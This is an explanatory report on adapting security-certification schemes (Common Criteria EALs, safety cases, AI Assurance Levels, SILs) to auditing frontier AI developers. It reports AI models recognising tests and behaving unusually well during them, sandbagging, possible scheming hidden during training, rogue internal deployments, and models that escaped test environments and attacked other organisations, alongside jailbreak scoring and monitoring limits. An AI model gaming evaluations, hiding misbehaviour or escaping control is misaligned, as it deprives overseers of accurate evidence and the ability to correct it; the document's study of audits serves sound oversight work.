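| 25 or more | Beyond high | EAL1 to EAL7 |

A product fails if even one attack succeeds that its target level requires it to resist. For example, a product aiming for EAL6 fails if an attack rated at 21 points succeeds, although it could have passed at EAL5. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators don't have to look for attacks harder than the level requires. An EAL4 certificate therefore gives a buyer no evidence about whether the product would withstand a team of experts with a year to attack it.

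The methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and lets certification bodies adjust them for different technologies. It also states that several flaws that are each hard to exploit can make a product easier to attack in combination. The points therefore depend on expert judgement, much like the 1985 risk index. They are still useful because evaluators who disagree can find out whether they differ on the attacker's skill or the time available.

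Evaluators can apply the same table to an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts searched each model for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biology. They needed about ten minutes to find one for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

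The following score is only an illustration, and no certification body has issued it. Suppose an attacker could do the same from ordinary accounts that nobody monitors.

- Time: less than a day of work, 0 points.
- Expertise: expert, 6 points.
- Knowledge: public, 0 points.
- Opportunity: unlimited, 0 points.
- Equipment: an ordinary computer, 0 points.

The total is 6, which would fail even EAL1. If the attacker also needed confidential information from the developer, the total would be 9, which would still fail. The smallest step on the scale is a whole day, so both models get the same score even though the second took about forty times as long to break. Under these assumptions, an attack would have to take an expert more than two weeks for the model to pass at EAL1 to EAL3. It would have to take more than two months for EAL4 and more than six months for EAL6.

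This is harsh on the developers in one respect, because Common Criteria vendors normally fix what the evaluators find and try again, and an AI company could do the same. But the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so evaluators might keep finding new ones after each fix. The illustration also leaves out monitoring. If the company watches for suspicious accounts and closes them, and the attack takes a week of access, the attack scores 1 point for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for opportunity, for a total of 11, which is enough for EAL3. A company may find it easier to gain points by catching attackers than by making the model harder to jailbreak.

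Scores can also fall after the evaluation. The methodology notes that attacks need less expertise once somebody distributes a tool for them. Similarly, a jailbreak that an expert posts online may work for anyone who can copy it. AI also helps attackers, so an evaluator who gave a flaw 4 points because an expert would need a month to find it has to score it again if an AI agent can find it overnight.

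### Evidence that AI developers can supply

Much of the evidence at EAL1 to EAL3 concerns how a company runs its affairs, and this works for AI with few changes.

Evidence of configuration control is the easiest for AI developers to supply. EAL1 requires a label that identifies the exact product, EAL2 adds a version-control system, and EAL5 extends control to the development tools. Model weights are files, so a developer can compute a digital fingerprint for them and show that customers get the same weights the evaluators examined. The record must also include the misuse filters, the routing rules and the company's hidden instructions to the model.

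Secure delivery works well for models whose weights the developer publishes, because anyone who downloads the weights can check their fingerprint. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so they have to rely on an evaluator who has traced them from the training cluster to the servers.

From EAL3 upwards, evaluators check the security of the developer's site. The methodology recommends visiting the site and interviewing staff, and its sample checklist includes whether the fence is strong and high enough. At an AI company, evaluators would want to know who can copy the weights, whether anyone would notice a copy leaving the building, and how well the test environments are isolated, none of which requires understanding how the model works internally.

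Independent evaluation can matter more than any of the evidence demanded at the higher levels. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Outside researchers had also found several security flaws, which the company at first dismissed. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports. An independent evaluator might not have found the same weaknesses, but would have looked for them without a release deadline.

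For AI, these controls should also cover the training data. Ordinary source code comes mostly from known programmers, whereas a model also learns from text by strangers and from automatically graded exercises. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 that partly address this. They call for automated and human review of training data and for tamper-proof records of training, evaluations and internal use. An evaluator could check such records much as they would check a version-control log.

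A well-run AI company could probably meet the paperwork requirements for EAL3. At EAL4, the evaluators also need the source code and a design that explains it.

### No design specification for learned weights

An AI company can give an evaluator its source code and a description of the model's architecture. The evaluator can read both to learn what calculations the model performs, but not why it refuses one request and accepts another. That depends on the weights, which training sets without anyone writing them. The company can hand over the weights too, but the evaluator can't read them the way a programmer reads code.

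AI companies publish documents about how their models should behave, and these resemble the functional specification that every level requires. But the companies can't supply a design that connects this specification to the weights by showing how the weights produce the behaviour. An evaluator could use such a design to judge how the model would behave in situations nobody has tested.

Interpretability research tries to recover something like this design by working out what goes on inside a trained network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which one of the company's models produced particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Tracing therefore gave an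 explanation of the model's behaviour that an evaluator could not have got by asking it. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each prompt was a single case, whereas a design specification has to cover every case.

Auditors have since begun to use such tools. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names the interpretability company Goodfire as one of four outside groups that examine its models from within the company. For certification, the tools are most useful for finding problems. Activity linked to deception is a good reason to withhold a certificate, but finding none doesn't establish that a model is honest, because the auditors may not have known what to look for. By late 2026, interpretability could add evidence at any level, but it could not replace the design documents at EAL4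 and above.

Another source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It is easier to read than weights, but it may not reflect everything that affects the answer, and it may be getting less informative. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them in October 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading". They ask companies not to go ahead with developments that would make this worse. A certificate that relied on readable reasoning would have to lapse if the reasoning stopped being readable.

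### What testing can establish

Without a design to inspect, AI evaluators rely heavily on testing, and the number of trials limits what testing can show. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

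| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that evaluators can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | More than 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | More than 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | More than 1 in 1,000,000 |

At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. If testing turns up a single failure, evaluators need about 4.7 million trials to support the claim that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

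Developers can afford to run three million short questions, but three million long tasks are harder to run. If each task takes an agent a day, ten thousand copies working in parallel need 300 days. In practice, another AI model also has to judge the results. If that model raises a false alarm once in ten thousand trials, people have to check 300 cases by hand. If it misses a tenth of the real failures, the bound gets about a tenth worse.

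The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A model could pass three million ordinary requests and still fail every time someone uses a particular jailbreak, so the attack score is much better evidence about deliberate misuse than a failure rate is.

Even without an attacker, real use can differ from the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Those evaluations had sampled the wrong kind of work, though their statistics were sound. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

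### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators of ordinary products can usually assume that the product behaves the same way for them as for everyone else. One exception was Volkswagen's diesel cars, in which engineers deliberately installed software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner during them. An AI model can learn to tell a test from real use without anyone intending it.

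In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

A test is less reliable as evidence if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Anthropic found evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its system card (2025), the safety report published with the model, says that the model identified many of the alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests.

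Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested an early version and saw no flagrant misalignment. But the model very often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. By September 2026, OpenAI's guidelines included tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, according to 卜.

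Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of three million clean trials, only 30,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real. The evaluators think they have ruled out a failure rate above one in a million, but they have only ruled out a rate above one in 10,000. They can't confidently correct for this because they don't know what share of tests the model recognises.

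Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, replay real conversations, or suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did. All three help, but evaluators can't be sure that any of them has worked completely. An AI certificate should therefore state how often the model showed signs of recognising the tests, next to the results. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also deliberately do badly on it.

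### Safety cases

A developer who can't write a specification can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a main claim, for example that a model will not give beginners significant help with a biological weapon. The developer divides this into smaller claims, supports each with evidence and explains why the evidence is good enough. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to use the method for the most capable AI models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

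The Common Criteria specifies in advance what evidence each level needs. With a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and has to persuade a reviewer that it suffices. That suits AI, because nobody yet knows what evidence to require. But it makes products hard to compare, since two companies could support the same claim with quite different evidence, and a customer would have no grade to go by. A scheme could still grade how deeply someone had checked each argument, as the AI Assurance Levels do.

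OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

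In the procedure 卜 describes, the argument has to cover the training, the sandbox and the monitoring. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The reviewers are a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company has to be ready to pause training if a new discovery undermines it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's adoption of safety cases, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

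Specialists in older safety-critical industries doubt that AI companies are using safety cases properly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that most work on AI safety cases starts after the model is finished and bases the claim of safety on tests that found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want the safety argument to start before training and continue until the system is retired.

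A safety case written at the end does come too late to change the design, and OpenAI's focus on training partly answers this criticism. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because an engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker wing spar will be, while a developer who changes the training data often has to test the finished model to find out the effect. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for AI than for an aeroplane.

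Another worry is that safety cases become what critics call "paper safety", documents written to justify a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who cite him, reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Both could be right, since Greenblatt is worried about companies that have to argue for a conclusion they want, and the reply describes how the method works when used well.

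Feakins and colleagues also give the example of a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. A hurried reviewer might miss the gap because the diagram looks complete. The same problem could arise with evaluation awareness. A safety case that cites three million clean trials needs a separate argument that the model didn't recognise them as tests, and nobody yet knows how to make that argument convincingly.

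OpenAI's dissent report should catch some of these gaps if staff feel free to write a critical one. Jasmine Wang, one of the three employees OpenAI fired in October, had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak up. That is one side of a dispute, but an outside reviewer should ask how often a dissent report has stopped a training run.

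## AI Assurance Levels: a four-level proposal for auditing frontier developers

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, grade audits by how much the auditor had to take on trust. For example, an outside reviewer who asks an AI company how often a dissent report has stopped a training run has to decide whether to believe the answer.

Suppose a company states that it tested a new model for hacking ability, found little, and released that same model to its customers.

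- AAL-1 auditors run some tests of their own, but otherwise largely take the company's word.
- AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that customers really get the model it tested.
- AAL-3 auditors follow the company's major training runs and releases as they happen, so they would probably notice a more dangerous model that it hadn't mentioned.
- AAL-4 auditors assume that the company may be actively deceiving them, and check its logs and chips for tampering.

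AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to catch lies as well. In a conversation for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the diesel cars that recognised emissions tests.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When the authors thought it would be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
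| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal describes its cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and its last two dates assume that heavy investment starts soon. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at AAL-2. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). For the smallest of these companies, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue.

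### What auditors do at each level

At AAL-1, auditors use an API, the interface through which programmers send requests to a model. They can test several versions of the system, read its chain of thought and switch its misuse filters on and off. The company also gives them written statements, an organisation chart and a few internal documents. The auditors test for dangerous abilities, try briefly to get past the safeguards and interview key staff. This can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models or deliberate concealment. A single organisation or small team can do the work if it discloses its conflicts of interest. The proposal's example of a conclusion is that three weeks of API access produced no evidence that the system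 can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. People in some other fields wouldn't call this an audit, but the proposal includes it because it is better than a company's self-assessment.

AAL-2 auditors get partial access to the company's internal information: its safety cases, samples of training data and logs, records of its computing power, and information about past incidents. They can remove any safeguard to examine the behaviour it was blocking. They reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations, check for sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test), and compare release checklists with accounts from staff in different departments. They can catch negligence, cherry-picked results and broken internal rules, but only in the areas they sample, and a company that lies skilfully or hides a training run can still fool them. The auditors should be accredited organisations, and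 people who move between them and the company should have to wait before working on its audits. In the proposal's example, the auditors reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure.

At AAL-3, several accredited auditors have full access to the company's models and the authority to examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety. They review major decisions as the company makes them, monitor its models automatically and study the models with interpretability research. The company can't pay the auditors, an oversight body receives their unredacted reports, and their certificates weaken automatically after important changes. The auditors should catch most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs if the records of computing power are good enough. They would still miss deception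 that relied on compromised monitoring, tampered hardware or collusion among several parties. They could conclude, for example, that they can see all major training runs and that the company's use of computing power leaves no room for a hidden run above an agreed size.

AAL-4 borrows methods from arms control. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart and rely on logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces. Whistleblowers can earn bounties for revealing unaccounted computing power. These auditors could catch even fairly small hidden training runs, or secret copies of a model without its safeguards. They would miss only completely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. Governments would probably have to take part. Auditors might conclude, for example, from hardware checks and cryptographic logs that a company has kept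 to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat. The United States and China could use such audits to verify an agreement without having to trust each other.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest counting a company among the most advanced if, within the past year, it has produced any system, released or not, that was no more than three months behind the best. Beyond this, they deliberately don't specify which companies need which level. The proposal therefore has no equivalent of the 1985 risk index, and an official who wanted to apply the levels would have to write one.

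### Abstraction errors

An abstraction error is a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from a correct finding about part of it. Suppose an auditor tests a company's public chatbot and finds that its filters reliably block help with cyberattacks. The company's engineers also use a stronger model that has no filters and can run code on the company's servers, but the auditor doesn't know it exists. The finding about the chatbot is true, but treating it as evidence that the company is safe is an abstraction error.

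This is a realistic worry. The OpenAI models that attacked other organisations in 2026 had escaped from test environments, so even a perfect audit of the products on sale would have missed the danger.

The paper describes three other ways to make the mistake. A company can change the configuration after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help once software has split the job into many harmless-looking steps. And a company can protect its public interface well but leave its model weights poorly secured, so that anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor checked.

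For these reasons, the proposal calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions about safety and under what pressures. The hardware matters because an auditor who knows how much computing power a company has, and how all of it was used, can tell whether there is room for a secret training run. The audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes this as the most expansive audit scope proposed in the literature, to its authors' knowledge.

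Such a wide scope suits regulators and the public, who have to deal with everything a company does, but it is less useful to customers. A hospital that wants to buy one model may learn little from a favourable finding about the developer as a whole, and would still need something like a Security Target for the version it's buying.

### How AALs differ from EALs

| | Evaluation Assurance Level | AI Assurance Level |
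|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators examine | One version of a product in one configuration | A company, including its models, hardware and governance |
| What increases with the level | The detail and formality of the design evidence, and the strength of the attacks a product must resist | The auditors' access to inside information, and their distrust of the company |
| How exact the requirements are | A fixed list that vendors can't shorten | A description of typical access and methods |
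| What happens if the findings are bad | The product gets no certificate | The auditor reports them, at the same level |

The last row matters most for using AALs in certification. The Common Criteria lets vendors choose most of their own claims, but a product with an EAL4 certificate has at least met those claims and resisted attacks up to a set strength. An AAL doesn't presuppose any safety standard. Auditors compare the company with its own policies, the law and good industry practice, and if they found terrible safeguards in an AAL-3 audit, it would still be an AAL-3 audit. That finding would be more credible than the same finding from an AAL-1 audit.

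In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. If a company's website showed only "AAL-2", readers would not see a finding like this, so a certificate should include the auditor's verdict next to the level.

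AALs also partly avoid the problem that stops AI developers at EAL4, which is that learned weights have no readable design. Auditors can examine how a company tested, released and protected a model without knowing how the model works internally. But the problem returns at AAL-3, where the authors expect "comprehensive interpretability research on models".

### Whether anyone carried out an AAL-2 audit in 2026

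Brundage and colleagues counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, and gave METR an unredacted draft of the argument to check. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review, which is roughly the limitation that AAL-1 implies.

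Outside assessments became much deeper in 2026, but none appears to have been labelled AAL-2. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

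The report examined companies and not just individual products, as Brundage and colleagues wanted. But the assessment covered only a month, and any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. An audit meant to detect deception can't allow silent withdrawal. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings.

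The best candidate for AAL-2 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes in detail. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount, and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

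In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic on one point. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

The duration, interviews and internal data of METR's study all fit AAL-2, but its scope was too narrow because it covered only how much AI speeds up AI research. A full AAL-2 audit would also include attacks on the misuse safeguards, checks of basic security controls and confirmation that customers get the models the auditors examined. METR's study took about half a person-year, so a full audit would take far more. On a strict reading, nobody is known to have completed an AAL-2 audit in 2026, although METR reached roughly that depth on one subject.

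A weakness of the scale is that each AAL combines depth with breadth, much as the Orange Book combined features with assurance, so a deep study of a narrow question has no natural grade. Brundage and colleagues do allow audits of single components, provided the conclusions relate them to the whole company. Separate levels for each subject, such as AAL-2 for the internal use of AI and AAL-1 for misuse safeguards, would be clearer and would show readers which subjects the auditors had barely examined.

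Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose this and describe which redactions mattered. Still, an AAL describes the auditor's confidence, and a reader who can't see the evidence has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

### Adoption and criticism

Companies have adopted deep outside assessment more readily than the assurance levels themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access", and OpenAI uses the term "embedded assessments". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators begin with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed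 reports at least every quarter. This is narrower than a company-wide audit but lasts longer than AAL-2 requires, and it is probably a more realistic next step.

Companies still control what outsiders may examine. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, which is a question AAL-3 auditors would have the authority to ask.

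Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the training process much earlier, including intermediate versions of the model, training data and how developers responded to warning signs. It argues that a model may begin to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, so that tests of the finished model find nothing. AAL-1 includes access to several versions, but auditors don't review training runs as they happen until AAL-3. If Apollo is right, an AAL-2 audit could miss one of the most serious problems even at an honest company.

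One technical obstacle to auditing has become smaller. Evaluators who test a model through its owner's API normally reveal their test questions, which the owner could use to train later models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google that used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read. AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

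The trial had gaps. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the report confirming what the enclave was running. The model fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest models. AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially and published no score. The trial protected the questions better than AAL-1 requires, but AVERI received none of the internal documents or interviews needed for AAL-2.

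Some critics doubt that more access produces better audits. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports the views of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also fears that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it hard to criticise them. The AALs answer the first complaint by including interviews from the start. The second is harder to answer because AAL-3 requires both years of close contact and more distrust.

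The models may add to the difficulty by responding differently to different users. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who works through an employee's account might see a slightly better-behaved model than customers do. Auditors at every level should therefore run some tests from ordinary accounts.

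### Other grades for AI

Several other schemes also give AI systems levels or certificates, but most of them grade something other than confidence.

Aviation has the closest equivalent to the EALs. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, assigns one of five levels according to how severe a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. The level therefore combines a judgement about danger with a list of required evidence, both of which the Pentagon kept in separate documents.

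One objective for level A is that tests exercise every condition in the program's decisions. This works poorly for neural networks because they perform nearly the same calculations for every input, so a few tests can cover all the code and reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has written separate guidance for machine learning, with its own three levels, which grade autonomy. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and level 3 systems act largely alone.

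IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), which grade how reliable a safety function must be. For a system in continuous use, SIL 1 means less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 means less than one per 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about three times as many hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand copies running in parallel could finish the SIL 1 test in under two weeks, but would need 34 years for SIL 4.

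Engineers normally support SIL 4 with evidence about the design, which AI developers lack. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI, addresses this by sorting AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs identifiable additional methods, and nobody can identify adequate methods for class III. Class III means much the same as the asterisk in the 1985 risk table, and it would probably include a large language model in charge of a safety function.

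AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that connects certification with insurance. It covers areas such as security, reliability and data protection, and an agent either meets the standard or doesn't. That is simpler for a business buying a customer-service agent, and unlike an AAL, it sets a minimum for the product. But a certificate is evidence of compliance and doesn't grade how thoroughly the auditor tested the agent, so the buyer has to find that out separately.

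The ratings in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) combine access with compliance. A system gets 1 if the assessors had too little access to judge it and 2 if they had enough access but found it fell short of basic industry expectations. Higher ratings mean better compliance, and the overall rating is the lowest given to any stage of the system's life cycle. Because refusing access earns the lowest rating, companies have a strong reason to grant it. But a buyer who sees only a 1 can't tell a secretive company with good safeguards from one that is hiding poor ones. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, but those conclusions would appear in the auditor's findings, not in the level.

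## Who writes the requirements that a product is evaluated against

An auditor at any AAL compares the company with its own policies, the law and good industry practice, so the result depends heavily on who wrote those standards and how strict they are. In computer security, government staff wrote the Orange Book's requirements. Under ITSEC and the early Common Criteria, each vendor largely wrote its own. In the United States, groups of officials, vendors and testers now write one set of requirements for each type of product.

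### Requirements from the government

The Orange Book gave every vendor the same targets, but those targets reflected what the military had wanted since about 1970. Lipner describes two Air Force users behind much of the early research. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service. When it occasionally had to classify a mission, it wanted people without clearances to keep using the same computers. The Air Force Data Service Center wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would apply to Top Secret data. Mandatory access control was meant for users like these, and the Orange Book required it from B1 upwards.

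The drafters assumed that other customers would want mandatory controls too. In their first public draft, B1 systems had to label data but did not have to stop a program from copying classified information into a file that less-cleared users could read. The final version added that requirement because the drafters expected mandatory controls to be used everywhere and didn't want programmers to have to write applications differently for B1 and B2. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need these controls and would not use them.

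Even the military had trouble with them. In the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, a system built on the standard mathematical model of mandatory control turned out to be almost unusable for email, and hard to use securely. The model forbids any flow of information to people with lower clearances. A program that has opened a Secret message therefore can't write an unclassified one, even if the user only wants to reply "Thanks". Designers could exempt certain trusted programs from the rule, and had to if they wanted a usable system, but the exemptions undermined the mathematical guarantee. (Carl Landwehr, who also criticised the risk index, co-wrote the laboratory's 1984 paper on the subject.)

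Mandatory controls reportedly worked for the Data Service Center. The government had written requirements that suited a customer it knew well, then applied them to everyone else.

Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the requirements meant. The first public draft, from May 1982, gave examples of systems that should qualify for each class, such as the Air Force's modified Multics for B2. The drafters removed these examples before the final version.

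IBM's RACF, one of the draft's examples of C2, received a C1. This was the first surprise, but it is weak evidence that the text was ambiguous. If Lipner is right that the problem was leftover data from deleted files, IBM could have predicted the rating from the Orange Book. A competing product, ACF2, had a control for such data and received a C2 at about the same time.

The dispute over "named objects" is better evidence. C2 systems had to control access to "named objects (e.g. files and programs)". The drafters had worked on computer security together for years and presumably knew what they meant, but other people had to apply the phrase. They had to decide whether a channel that two running programs use to exchange data was a named object. If it was, the vendor had to add access controls and audit records to it. They also had to decide whether a C2 system could contain any objects without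 such controls, and how far the login and audit rules applied to operators in the machine room, who could handle the disks and printouts anyway.

Evaluators and vendors argued about such points in an online forum that the government's evaluation centre set up in 1985. The forum had more than 2,500 entries by 2000. One entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

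Requirements could also grow without a change to the text. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on more because they couldn't otherwise understand the products. Vendors added staff or hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were of little use to the developers. The centre eventually set up a formal process for interpreting the criteria, but vendors found the process opaque and one-sided.

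A rule that an AI model must not give "significant" help with a weapon is likely to cause similar arguments. Publishing worked examples with the rule, and adding each new decision to them, would prevent some of those arguments.

### Requirements from the vendor

ITSEC combined German evaluation classes with a British "claims language", in which vendors could state their products' goals and the controls used to meet them. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) shows why vendors might want this freedom. None of the computers that then had an Orange Book rating included network software in the evaluated version. Many customers would connect them to a network anyway, which formally voided the evaluation. A government-funded project called LOCK went beyond A1 in both features and assurance, but it could not receive a higher rating.

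A vendor that writes its own Security Target can claim credit for networking or for unusually strong protection. It can also leave networking out and get a high grade for the rest of the product.

Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006) reviewed the American scheme in *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*. NIAP, which runs the scheme, began as a joint effort of the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Evaluations frequently ended with changes to the product or to the vendor's claims. If a product did not meet a claim, the vendor could sometimes delete the claim, and the grade would look the same. *EAL Certification is Dead*, by Forum Systems, a company that sells security products, shares Anderson's complaint about narrow targets and adds that vendors advertised the high level without mentioning how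 little it covered.

Some vendors disliked writing Security Targets for a different reason. *Symantec* (2007), an article in Route Fifty's online archive, quotes Wesley Higaki, who ran product certifications at the software company Symantec, as saying that parts of the document required knowing what the finished software would look like. Most companies were halfway through development before they knew enough to write it. This problem is worse for AI developers, who often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

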